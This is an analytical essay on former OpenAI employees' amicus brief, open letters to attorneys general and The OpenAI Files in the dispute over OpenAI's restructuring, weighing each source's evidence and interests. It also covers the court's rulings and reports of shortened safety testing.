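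A reader can think each step in this chain is at least as likely as not and still be far from believing its conclusion. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there is an 80% chance that Altman lied about the agreements. If he did, there is a 60% chance that he was also deceiving staff about other important matters, and if he was, there is a 50% chance that the Charter was one of them. The chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 24%. The Charter could have been a smoke screen even if Altman told the truth about the exit agreements, so 24% is a minimum for the conclusion, and the actual chance could be higher.

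Markov's claim that the Charter provided "no real check" on OpenAI doesn't depend on motives, since a sincere Charter can also fail to restrain a company. But the claim is in some tension with the brief, which argued that staff took the Charter seriously and that nonprofit control protected something valuable. If the Charter never restrained anyone, the public had less to lose from the restructuring. Both can be true if employees believed in the Charter while executives ignored it, or if the nonprofit's legal power was worth keeping for a future board that might use it. Markov himself wanted the nonprofit to keep control, so he presumably thought that power had some value even though, in his view, OpenAI's leaders had not respected it.

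### Interests on both sides

Markov told Goldman that he had more to lose than to gain by taking part. "A large fraction of my life's savings are in OpenAI equity", he wrote, and he expected to lose a lot of money if Musk won. His OpenAI shares are therefore unlikely to have motivated the accusation. His job gives him an opposing incentive, because his employer, Anthropic, competes with OpenAI for customers, investors and researchers and could benefit if OpenAI is damaged. That incentive is stronger if Anthropic pays him partly in shares.

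Neither interest settles whether he was right. The equity is good evidence that he was sincere, but sincerity doesn't make his reasoning sound, and the reasoning is the weak part of his declaration. He had also worked under the exit terms he was complaining about, which could have given him a grievance as well as knowledge of them.

An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company was turning its for-profit arm into a PBC, "the same structure as other AI labs like Anthropic" and xAI, and added that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic. Goldman reported that the company did not comment directly on the allegations about Altman.

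The reply contains a fair challenge, since people who work at a PBC cannot easily maintain that no PBC should build advanced AI. The twelve had instead objected that an existing charity would give up control of a business after using that control to win over employees and donors. Anthropic and xAI had no controlling charity to remove. The comparison with xAI is more damaging to Musk, who had founded one PBC and was suing to prevent another.

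The signatories' association with Musk was also a problem for them, since anything that slowed OpenAI down would benefit his company. Markov responded on X that the filing had "nothing to do with Elon Musk and everything to do with the public interest". The twelve told the court that their interest in the case came from having helped to shape OpenAI's mission and structure. That experience qualified them to comment, but it also gave them a stake in being right about what they had helped to build.

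### Why the judge refused the brief

Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected the brief on 1 May 2025, less than three weeks after Lessig filed it. She gave her reasons in one sentence of a footnote in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025), writing that the brief made "factual assertions" and would not help her understand the legal questions in the pending motions.

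The judge was considering a motion to dismiss, in which OpenAI and Microsoft argued that Musk would have no valid legal claim even if every fact he alleged was true. Piedmont Exedra's *Judge's ruling gives Musk green light to press forward* notes that defendants file such motions in most complex cases. The judge assumes the complaint's allegations are true and asks whether the law would then provide a remedy, so a witness who confirms an allegation doesn't help her decide the motion.

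Many of the legal issues also concerned Musk in particular. For example, he had accused OpenAI of false advertising because its founding announcement in December 2015 promised work free from the need to make a profit. The judge dismissed that claim. According to his complaint, Musk had agreed to fund the project in June 2015, and his exhibits showed that he had helped write the announcement. He therefore could not have relied on it, and what a safety researcher heard in a job interview several years later was irrelevant to that question.

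The judge let Musk pursue five other claims against OpenAI and its leaders, including fraud and breach of charitable trust. What OpenAI had promised could matter at trial, but evidence of it would normally come from witnesses. Musk's lawyers could call former employees to testify, and OpenAI's lawyers could cross-examine them. A brief full of recollections would have put the same assertions before the judge without cross-examination. Markov's declaration had more standing than the rest of the filing because it was sworn, but OpenAI's lawyers had not had a chance to question him either.

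In her refusal, the judge did not find any of the claims false, assess Markov's honesty or reasoning, or decide whether Altman had said what the twelve remembered. The refusal kept the employees' assertions out of the material she could rely on, and OpenAI did not have to answer them in court. In the same footnote, she turned down OpenAI's request that she take account of documents from an earlier state-court case, because she did not find them helpful. The case ended without settling the employees' claims, because the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

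### The brief the judge accepted

An earlier amicus brief had reached much the same conclusion. Encode, which has more than 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries and co-sponsored an unsuccessful California bill on AI safety, filed it on 27 December 2024 in support of Musk's request for a preliminary injunction. The judge had already accepted that brief, according to *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a pseudonymous Effective Altruism Forum post whose writer had gone through the court filings.

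Consent does not explain the difference. Musk's side agreed to Encode's filing, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not, and Microsoft filed an opposition. A judge can accept an amicus brief over a party's objection. Encode noted that Judge Gonzalez Rogers had accepted such briefs in an earlier case, so she had no general rule against them.

The two briefs overlapped. Encode also quoted the Charter's promise to assist a competitor, and asked how a company that had to seek a return for investors could keep it. But its lawyers based their case on statutes, court decisions and public statements. They cited a Delaware ruling, *Oberly v. Kirby*, which gives those who control a charitable corporation a special duty to advance its charitable goals. They contrasted this duty with Delaware's law on PBCs, under which directors owe the public no duty that a member of the public could enforce. They added that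 control over the development of AGI was a charitable asset, which the nonprofit should not sell at any price.

Timing probably explains more. Encode filed while the judge was considering an injunction and devoted its brief to the public interest, one of the four factors a court must weigh in that decision. The Delaware attorney general's brief, which the judge also accepted, came at the same stage. The former employees filed more than five weeks after she had refused the injunction, when only the motions to dismiss were before her and she no longer had to weigh the public interest. Her wording fits this explanation, since she said only that the brief was unhelpful for the motions then pending.

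The explanation is incomplete, because she also objected to the "factual assertions". Encode had also included facts, citing a poll in which 86% of voters believed that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe and quoting Altman several times. But anyone could look those up, and Encode did not claim to have witnessed anything. The former employees described private meetings and conversations, and Markov accused a defendant of lying. The filings differed in both timing and content, so it is impossible to tell exactly how much each difference mattered.

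Filing in December would probably not have changed the result for the twelve former employees, although the judge could have used their evidence then. Courts weigh facts when they decide on an injunction and can even consider hearsay. In March the judge had faulted xAI for offering no investor's declaration, and Markov at least offered a sworn statement. But the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused the injunction on this claim because it was unclear whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, and nobody who joined in 2018 or later could say much about that. The former employees had the most to offer on the public interest, where the judge had already sided with Musk, provided a trust existed.

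## The open letters to the attorneys general

Six days after the twelve former employees asked to be heard in Musk's case, a larger group wrote an open letter to Attorneys General Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware, who could stop the restructuring regardless of that case. The letter, Not For Private Gain (2025), is dated 17 April 2025 and relies almost entirely on public documents, so readers can check most of it.

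### Who wrote and signed it

Three people wrote most of the 25-page letter, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*. Page Hedley is a lawyer who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018. Sunny Gandhi was the political director of Encode, whose brief Judge Gonzalez Rogers had accepted. Tyler Whitmer founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. They sent the letter on 17 April and published it on 23 April.

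Thirty-five people and two organisations signed. They include professors of law and business, the Nobel-winning economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Margaret Mitchell. Lawrence Lessig, who represented the twelve former employees in court, signed too.

Ten of the 35 had worked at OpenAI: Hedley, Scott Aaronson, Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ryan Lowe, Gretchen Krueger, Girish Sastry, Nisan Stiennon and Anish Tondwalkar. An Associated Press report in Newsday also gave ten, but Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counted nine because she left out Hedley. SiliconANGLE's *Former OpenAI staff and AI experts ask Attorneys General* (2025) counted eleven, four of them anonymous current employees. Those numbers match the Right to Warn letter of June 2024, and the article quotes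 passages missing from the April letter, so it seems to have mixed up the two letters.

Adler, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Krueger and Sastry had also signed the amicus brief, so 17 different former employees signed the brief, the letter or both.

One advantage of the letter over the brief was that people could sign it without taking Musk's side. Hedley told the Associated Press that some signatories supported Musk's lawsuit while others were "understandably cynical" about it. Hinton said he was happy to see an effort to hold OpenAI to its mission that did not involve Musk.

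### Why no price would be enough

The signatories began with OpenAI's articles of incorporation, under which the charity's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Building AGI is only one way to pursue it. OpenAI's leaders had drawn the same distinction. In 2019 Greg Brockman told an interviewer that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it" but to make sure it goes well for the world.

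The signatories argued that whoever builds AGI will sometimes have to choose between profit and public benefit, and that nonprofit control gives that choice to directors who must put the public first. They supported this with OpenAI's own words. One footnote in the letter cites a 2019 online exchange in which Brockman was asked why OpenAI had not become a PBC. He replied that it had needed to write its own rules, including a fiduciary duty to the Charter and full control by the nonprofit. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to adopt the PBC form, which Brockman had explained was not enough.

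The rest of the argument is legal. From the special duty in *Oberly v. Kirby*, the Delaware ruling that Encode had also cited, the signatories concluded that giving up control would be *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the corporation's legal powers. A high price could change that only if the money served the purpose as well as control did, and they gave two reasons why it could not:

- No amount of money could buy the nonprofit as much influence over AGI as it already had.
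- OpenAI planned to spend the proceeds on health care, education and science, which are good causes but not the one in its articles.

The signatories compared the restructuring plan to a hypothetical charity, set up to promote the safe use of nuclear technology, selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. They also cited a 2002 case in which Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to stop a charitable trust from selling its controlling stake in the chocolate maker Hershey. The court found that even a premium for control would be inadequate. That ruling does not bind Delaware or California, and the signatories called it only "instructive".

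The claim that no price could be enough is hard to defend. Obsolete's reporter, who was sympathetic to the letter, suggested that a truly independent nonprofit with $150 billion could lobby for binding safeguards on every AI developer. Control of OpenAI, by the reporter's reasoning, covers only one company, which others could overtake if it slowed down. But OpenAI was not offering to create anything like that nonprofit, and the attorneys general only had to judge the deal it proposed.

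The signatories' objection to that deal is stronger because it holds even if control has a price. OpenAI had promised "one of the best resourced non-profits in history", but the nonprofit would get its shares in exchange for its existing claim on profits, which was already very valuable. The announcement gave no separate value for control, so the nonprofit might have given up control for nothing.

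They also pointed out that OpenAI had never explained why simplifying its capital structure, as investors demanded, required removing nonprofit control. They were probably right that it didn't require this, since SoftBank later paid in full while the nonprofit remained in charge.

In a reply reported by Goldman, OpenAI said that the nonprofit "will be strengthened" and that any changes would help the broader public benefit from AI. It again compared itself to Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work", and xAI. The group answered that none of the letter's former OpenAI employees worked at Anthropic. OpenAI had probably reused its reply to the amicus brief, which Todor Markov of Anthropic had signed. The comparison also failed to address the signatories' argument. They had written that a commercial company could in principle build AGI responsibly, but they objected to OpenAI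 dropping a commitment from which it had repeatedly benefited.

### Six safeguards and how certain their loss was

The letter contains a table of six safeguards and what would happen to each one. Its entries are reproduced here with the reasons that the signatories gave in the text:

| Safeguard | April 2025 | Proposed restructuring | Reason for the second entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit ranks below the charitable purpose | Yes | No | PBC directors must consider shareholders' financial interests |
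| Leaders owe the purpose a duty that attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No | Only shareholders can sue over a PBC's balance of profit and purpose |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit owns the rest | Yes | Rumored no | Press reports that recent investments depended on removing the cap |
| Most directors are independent | Yes | Unknown | OpenAI had not commented |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | No by default | OpenAI had not commented, but a company normally owns what it builds |
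| OpenAI will stop competing with and assist a safety-conscious project | Yes | Unknown | OpenAI had not commented |

The labels show how much support each claim has, a distinction Markov's declaration did not make. A lawyer can check the two plain "no" entries against Delaware law. "No by default" is a legal forecast that OpenAI could have proved wrong by adding special terms. "Rumored no" depends on journalists' sources and was confirmed in May, when OpenAI announced that it would drop the caps.

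The signatories were less careful in the text, where they wrote that the restructuring would eliminate "most, if not all" of the safeguards. Their own table listed only two of the six as certain to go, so "most" is accurate only if the rumour and the default also count as losses.

The "yes" column lists what OpenAI had committed to, mostly as the company described it, since the full operating agreement was not public. It does not show that the safeguards worked. The signatories partly conceded this when they wrote that the safeguards had apparently not been enough to stop management from trying to remove them. They therefore asked the attorneys general to do more than block the plan. They wanted a board with its own staff and budget, a majority of directors with no financial interest in the company, and the removal of any director who had undermined the integrity of the decision.

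### Where the six criticisms came from

OpenAI could argue that the world would be better off if it built AGI before its competitors, and that anything that helped it compete would therefore serve its mission. The signatories answered with six criticisms of the company's record. The legal argument does not depend on these criticisms, but they are the part of the letter closest to what departing employees had been saying since 2024.

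Every criticism has a footnote, and none of the footnotes cites a signatory's own experience:

- The complaint that OpenAI broke its promise of 20% of its computing power comes from Kahn, whose anonymous sources backed up what Jan Leike had said.
- The complaint about non-disparagement agreements comes from Kelsey Piper's reporting for Vox.
- The claim that OpenAI supported regulation in public and lobbied against it in private combines a New York Times article about Altman in Washington with a Time report on OpenAI's lobbying in the European Union, both from June 2023.
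- To accuse Altman of inconsistency, the signatories cited an OpenAI essay from February 2023, which they took to mean that the world might soon need to limit computing power. They contrasted it with a Wall Street Journal report a year later that he was seeking trillions of dollars to expand the supply of chips. They added that he was dealing with "U.S. adversaries".
- The two complaints about safety testing come from the Washington Post in July 2024 and the Financial Times in April 2025.

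Of these claims, the one about non-disparagement agreements is the best documented, because Vox published leaked documents. The two charges of hypocrisy are weaker. A company can support regulation in general and oppose a particular provision, and Altman could have changed his mind about computing power in a year. The signatories wrote that OpenAI "reneged" on the 20% promise, which is a stronger claim than Kahn's evidence supports, since the promise had no clear schedule.

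The signatories also anticipated the objection that a list of failures under nonprofit control suggests such control does not work. They replied in a footnote that the answer to a broken commitment is to enforce it, not remove it. That makes sense to an attorney general, who can enforce it, but it means that much of the structure's value lay in what officials or a future board might do with it.

### The reports of rushed and shortened safety tests

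The two testing complaints concern different models. The Washington Post's report, which the Sun Journal reprinted, covered the compressed testing of GPT-4o in the spring of 2024. Three people told the Post anonymously that safety team members had felt pressured to rush through a new testing procedure to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a launch party.

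OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the launch had been stressful but that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and would allow more time in future. A representative of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the Post he thought a week had been enough to complete them, but he admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do it.

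He also described precautions that the letter leaves out. In April he had agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held practice runs and arranged for human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

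Both sides agreed that the tests took a week and were rushed because of the launch date, so the letter's claim that OpenAI hurried testing to meet a release schedule is well supported. The fallback plan makes the episode less alarming, because a company with a tested substitute can still launch on time if it finds a problem. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have switched models days before a launch.

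The Financial Times report appeared on 11 April 2025, the day the twelve former employees filed their brief. It cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They said OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its models. Testers had been able to spend six months on GPT-4. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," one current tester said, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

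The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* described two more specific complaints. The first was that OpenAI had committed to testing fine-tuned versions of its models but had reportedly done so only with older, less capable models. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on specialised material, and testers use it to find out how dangerous a model could become if someone adapted it, for example to help make a biological weapon. The second complaint was that testers sometimes examined checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model that OpenAI continues to develop before release. A former technical employee called that bad practice.

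OpenAI answered that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard required fine-tuning, and that the company followed best practice and documented its methods openly. When Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on testing models for dangerous capabilities.

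The fall from six months to a few days measures testing time rather than thoroughness, and automation could account for part of it. It also did not apply to every tester. The outside evaluator METR had three weeks with OpenAI's o3 model before its release, according to The Decoder. METR still called this "a relatively short time", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model* includes a later clarification that METR did not mean it had less time than for o1, an earlier model.

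The complaint about fine-tuning is more serious, because faster testing does not make up for a test that nobody ran. Part of this complaint can be checked in OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, which gives a fine-tuning result for the older GPT-4o and none for newer models. The signatories did not use this detail. They quoted the Financial Times' general finding that testing had become less thorough and kept the word "reportedly", which they left out when describing the GPT-4o tests.

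Some of the critics quoted in the press also signed the joint documents. City AM quoted Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, in its article on the Financial Times report, and the Post quoted William Saunders, who signed the amicus brief. A reader who treats the press reports and the joint documents as separate confirmation of each other would count some critics twice.

### What the former employees added

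The letter would read almost the same if the ten former employees had not signed it. It contains no internal documents or recollections of meetings, and it mentions the amicus brief only in a footnote.

The former employees who spoke to the press did not supply inside information either. Hedley told the Associated Press that OpenAI had increasingly cut corners on safety testing and rushed out products to get ahead of competitors, but he had left in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, so he was describing what he had seen from outside. Tondwalkar, who was on the technical staff until 2024, warned that OpenAI's promise to assist a competitor could "vanish overnight", but that promise is in the published Charter. Stiennon said that OpenAI "may one day build technology that could get us all killed" and that its duty to humanity ruled out giving up nonprofit control. These are opinions about risk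 and law, and his two years at OpenAI do little to confirm them.

Their signatures are still some evidence that the letter's quotations give a fair picture. Accurate quotations can mislead if they leave out context, and people who had worked under the nonprofit were well placed to notice. All of the ten except Hedley worked at OpenAI at some point after it created the capped-profit company in 2019. If staff had always thought of nonprofit control as a formality, some of these nine would probably have known, and they would have had less reason to sign. The evidence is modest, though, because only ten people had to be willing to sign, out of the thousands OpenAI has employed, and former staff who disagreed with the letter could stay silent.

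Relying on public sources also let people who still owed OpenAI a duty of confidentiality make a detailed argument without disclosing anything confidential. They could send it to officials with the power to demand documents that former staff could not publish. The signatories gave the attorneys general 13 questions to investigate, including which alternatives the board had considered, whether any director would receive shares in the new company, and who would own AGI. Former employees may have known which questions to ask even where they could not reveal the answers.

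The former OpenAI employees also attracted attention. Goldman's headline was about them, although they made up less than a third of the signatories.

### The follow-up of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. A week later five people sent the attorneys general a second letter under the same name, Not For Private Gain (2025). They were Hedley, Whitmer, Vivian Dong of Whitmer's organisation, Nathan Calvin of Encode, and Michael Dorff, a law professor at UCLA. Only Hedley had worked at OpenAI. The dispute had shifted to what "control" of a PBC would mean under Delaware law. Dorff had written a book about PBCs, so his expertise was more relevant to that question than a former AI researcher's.

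The five welcomed the announcement as possibly "a step in the right direction". But OpenAI had published few details, so they assessed the plan's default form, which is what Delaware law would provide if OpenAI added no special terms. Three entries in their table of safeguards changed:

- The priority of purpose over profit went from "no" to "no by default".
- The duty that attorneys general can enforce also went from "no" to "no by default".
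- The cap on profits went from "rumored no" to "no", because OpenAI had now said that it would move to ordinary shares.

No entry changed to "yes". The entry for ownership of AGI stayed at "no by default", and those for the independent board and the promise to assist a competitor stayed at "unknown".

The signatories made three legal objections. The first was that directors of a public benefit corporation have to balance the mission against profit no matter who appoints them. The nonprofit could fire directors who put profit first, but their replacements would have the same duties and might feel bound to make the same decision.

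Their second objection was that the nonprofit would lose most of the authority it had as the company's manager. A controlling shareholder normally has much less power than a manager. It can elect directors, sometimes remove them, and vote on major transactions. They quoted a Delaware Supreme Court opinion, under which holding a majority of the votes does not by itself put a shareholder "in a position of active control". In *Group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring raises concerns about new revamp plan*, Tong gave the ability to fire executives as an example of the day-to-day power at stake.

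The last objection followed from this. Attorneys general supervise the nonprofit's board, not the PBC's, so if the nonprofit's board could no longer make the company put the mission first, the attorneys general could not do so either.

The five proposed a change to the PBC's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, so that directors would owe their primary duty to the mission and the Charter. They also wanted one of two ways to enforce that duty:

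- a contract giving the nonprofit at least the powers it had under the operating agreement, including the power to fire the PBC's directors and executives; or
- another enforcement system, written into the certificate, that was at least as independent and strong as the attorneys general's existing oversight.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "The nonprofit would continue to have control over the PBC, full stop," according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s for-profit plan switch isn’t enough, opponents say* (2025). This did not answer the objections, because the five had already assumed that the nonprofit would have enough votes to control the PBC's board. They argued that votes would give it less power than it already had.

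OpenAI told California's attorney general more, confirming in a letter to his office that the nonprofit could fire the PBC's directors, according to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*. This settled a point the five had left open but did not change the directors' obligations to the mission. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) records that the attorneys general eventually secured a version of the primary duty, limited to decisions about safety and security.

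The written objections were more careful than some of the publicity around them. 80,000 Hours' *Don’t believe OpenAI’s “nonprofit” spin (emergency pod with Tyler Whitmer)* introduced an interview with Whitmer by calling OpenAI's concession "in itself largely meaningless". In their letter, Whitmer and his co-signatories had called the concession encouraging and explained which terms would give it substance. The letter's conditional wording was more accurate, because much depended on terms that OpenAI had not yet disclosed.

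### The August letter to OpenAI

Many of those terms were still unknown to the public by the summer. On 4 August 2025, more than 100 signatories published another open letter, addressed to OpenAI. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, organised it with the April letter's lead authors and EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 philanthropic, labour and nonprofit organisations in California. Encode (2025) listed Hinton, Hart, Russell, Lessig, the cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin and the actor Stephen Fry among the signatories.

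They accused OpenAI of "sitting on both sides of the table in a closed boardroom", in a passage quoted by Al-Sibai, in *Top AI Experts Concerned That OpenAI Has Betrayed Humankind*. Because the charity exists to benefit humanity, they wrote as its legal beneficiaries. They asked OpenAI seven questions, which covered:

- whether it would still have a legal duty to put its charitable mission first;
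- what role the nonprofit would have;
- whether the nonprofit's directors had financial conflicts of interest;
- what would happen to the caps on investors' profits;
- whether it would commercialise AGI;
- whether it would keep its commitments under the Charter;
- what the nonprofit's operating agreement with the company contained.

Most of these questions restate rows of the April table. This suited the evidence, since several entries had been "unknown" only because OpenAI had not commented. Questions also could not turn out to be false, although the letter's language about a closed boardroom left little doubt about what its signatories suspected.

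Encode counted nine "former OpenAI team members" among the signatories. *OpenAI sparks trust crisis*, a forum post about the letter, lists them as Aaronson, Adler, Hedley, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Krueger, Sastry, Rosie Campbell and Helen Toner. Toner had been a director of the nonprofit, not an employee, and had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. The other eight had signed the amicus brief, the April letter or both, so the August letter added no new former employees, though it brought in many more outsiders.

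The same post reported that OpenAI had not replied publicly. Briefly's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reported that more than 10,000 people eventually signed the letter. It also reported that OpenAI sent a process server with legal documents to the home of the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, on 19 August. The visit came fifteen days after the letter, but the timing alone does not show that the letter prompted it.

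Some of the questions remained open long after the restructuring. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) was still asking OpenAI to confirm its promise to assist a safety-conscious competitor and to explain how it would do so.

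## The OpenAI Files

On 18 June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, a website that gathers criticism of OpenAI from news reports, former employees, legal complaints and the company's own announcements. The former employees quoted there did not write or sign it, whereas everyone who signed the open letters had agreed to the same text.

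Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder and sole employee according to Briefly, spent about a year collecting public information on OpenAI and a month turning it into a report. The report was more than 50 pages and 10,000 words long, Field wrote in *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works*. Johnston is also a campaigner, and he discussed using the tactics of animal-rights watchdogs on AI companies in a Future of Life Institute Podcast interview, *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics* (2025). The Tech Oversight Project campaigns on large technology companies in general.

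### Twelve findings in four areas

The compilers grouped their material under restructuring, the chief executive's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest. Each area has three main findings, and a forum post titled *Major Areas of Concern* reproduces all twelve. Their support varies a good deal:

| Area | Finding, in short | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Restructuring | OpenAI plans to drop the cap on investors' returns | OpenAI's own announcement |
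| Restructuring | The nonprofit's board may lose powers it needs | Legal forecast |
| Restructuring | Investors pressed for the changes | OpenAI's own explanation |
| CEO's integrity | Senior staff tried to remove Altman at all three companies he ran | Insiders' accounts |
| CEO's integrity | Altman denied knowing about the exit agreements but had signed related papers | Leaked documents, plus an inference about what he knew |
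| CEO's integrity | Altman repeatedly lied to directors | Insiders' accounts, plus an inference about intent |
| Transparency and safety | OpenAI used vested equity to silence leavers | Leaked documents |
| Transparency and safety | OpenAI rushed and cut back safety tests | Anonymous testers quoted in the press |
| Transparency and safety | Insiders described recklessness and secrecy | Statements by current and former staff |
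| Conflicts of interest | Directors have outside investments that gain from OpenAI's partnerships | Records of investments, plus an inference about their effect |
| Conflicts of interest | Altman played down his financial interest | His past statements and an estimate of his wealth |
| Conflicts of interest | Nobody has announced a recusal from the restructuring decision | Absence of an announcement |

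The OpenAI Files is most careful in its findings on the restructuring. It says OpenAI was "potentially disempowering the nonprofit", which was about the right strength of claim while most terms of the May 2025 plan were still secret. It also links investors' demands to unlimited returns rather than to the end of nonprofit control, and SoftBank's published conditions support this.

The compilers used looser wording in the website's introduction, where they described OpenAI as "trading its legal obligation to humanity" for unlimited returns, as though the loss were certain. In their press release, The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the two groups wrote at the start that the restructuring "would weaken" OpenAI's legal obligations, but further down that it "could" remove legal safeguards.

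*The OpenAI Files* recommends that OpenAI keep the profit caps, give its mission priority and accept stronger oversight. Filonov's article for the business site Oninvest, also titled *The OpenAI Files*, includes a new investigation of Altman among the recommendations. Filonov doubts that anyone will force OpenAI to follow any of them.

### How the compilers built it

The groups counted more than 200 sources, including "testimonies from dozens of ex-employees". Field described the material as public information, such as corporate disclosures, legal complaints, open letters and media reports, so that phrase may not mean that former staff gave evidence to the compilers. Nolan (2025) likewise noted in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that much of it had already appeared in the press. The new parts were the arrangement, the charts, and what Field called the groups'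 "best guess" at OpenAI's corporate structure and Altman's investments.

The OpenAI Files is easy to check because it collects published material. Its front page, for example, contrasts OpenAI's 2019 promise to put its mission "ahead of generating returns for investors" with the company's December 2024 plan for a public benefit corporation that would balance the two, and links to the 2019 announcement. In June 2025, OpenAI still intended to create the corporation, so the contrast was fair.

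The 200 sources in "The OpenAI Files" represent fewer than 200 witnesses. The front page features six critical items from or about insiders, all tied to two short periods. A Washington Post report and the quotations from Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever concern the events around Altman's dismissal in November 2023. Jan Leike's post, the Vox report on exit agreements and a New York Times article about the Right to Warn group date from May and June 2024.

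The OpenAI Files is a collection of "documented concerns", so its compilers had no reason to look for employees who thought OpenAI was behaving well. It can show that a criticism exists and where it came from, but not how many staff shared it.

Johnston told Field that he and his colleagues were doing an "archival project" and leaving readers to draw their own conclusions, but parts of the text don't read that way. The introduction calls the restructuring "the final unmasking" of a company, and in the press release Sacha Haworth, the Tech Oversight Project's executive director, accused Altman of lying, self-dealing and refusing to invest in safety. One section is headed "A Culture of Recklessness and Secrecy". The New York Times had used those words to describe what a group of insiders "say is" the culture at OpenAI, but the heading omits the attribution.

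The OpenAI Files presents OpenAI's side mainly through the company's past statements. The summary of findings mentions Altman's denials to rebut them, and it omits OpenAI's reply, which the Washington Post had printed, that it had not cut corners when testing GPT-4o. When asked about the collection itself, OpenAI declined to comment to Field and did not respond to Nolan.

The groups stated that they had received no funding, editorial direction or other support from Musk, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft or any other competitor of OpenAI. The statement rules out the most obvious conflicts of interest but doesn't identify who paid for the work.

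### What Murati and Sutskever said about Altman

The front page's most prominent criticism of Altman's leadership comes from two people who had worked directly under him. Murati, the former chief technology officer, said, "I don't feel comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI." Sutskever said he did not think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI".

Both quotations come from one article in The Atlantic, which the journalist Karen Hao adapted from her book *Empire of AI*. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* reports that she based it on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. Few of them could have heard either remark. Sutskever, for example, made his to three board members. Nolan's article quotes the same two remarks and credits Hao, so it is not separate confirmation.

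The website quotes both remarks accurately but leaves out the context. Both speakers were still at OpenAI when they made the remarks in 2023, and both signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return within days of his dismissal. The website dates the remarks to 15 May 2025, when The Atlantic published them, and notes beside each name that the speaker left in 2024, so a reader could easily think the remarks were made after the speakers had left. Sutskever's change of side doesn't necessarily mean that he had changed his mind about Altman, since Hao reported that he feared OpenAI would fall apart, but readers need to know about it to weigh the quotations.

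Sutskever explained the basis of his view on 1 October 2025, when lawyers in Musk's case questioned him under oath. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, which he opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. He had not checked her accounts with the other people involved, because it "didn't occur" to him and he fully believed her.

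The memo also alleged that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, and he never asked Lightcap about it. The OpenAI Files also claims that senior employees tried to remove Altman at Loopt (his first start-up), Y Combinator and OpenAI. Its summary supports the claim for Loopt, but for Y Combinator it says only that he was "forced out", not that senior employees did it. Gizmodo later summarised a magazine investigation that also reported the complaints at Loopt and his removal from Y Combinator.

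Sutskever did have some first-hand evidence. He testified that Altman had told him and his colleague Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. He also had reasons to avoid criticizing OpenAI, because he still held a financial interest in it and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. Yet when OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he answered no.

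Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, complained about her dealings with him. She was not a fully separate source either. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, describes Murati, Toner and Sutskever all starting to document his actions before the dismissal. It is also hard to tell how many separate sources the earlier press accounts had. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser attributed Sutskever's complaint that Altman was bad-mouthing the board to two unnamed people, who could have been Sutskever's confidants.

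Dario and Daniela Amodei are the clearest independent source of this criticism of Altman. They left OpenAI in 2020 and, according to Hao's book, as quoted by Nolan, described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". They could not have taken that view from Murati's 2023 screenshots. However, they now run Anthropic and have an interest in OpenAI's reputation.

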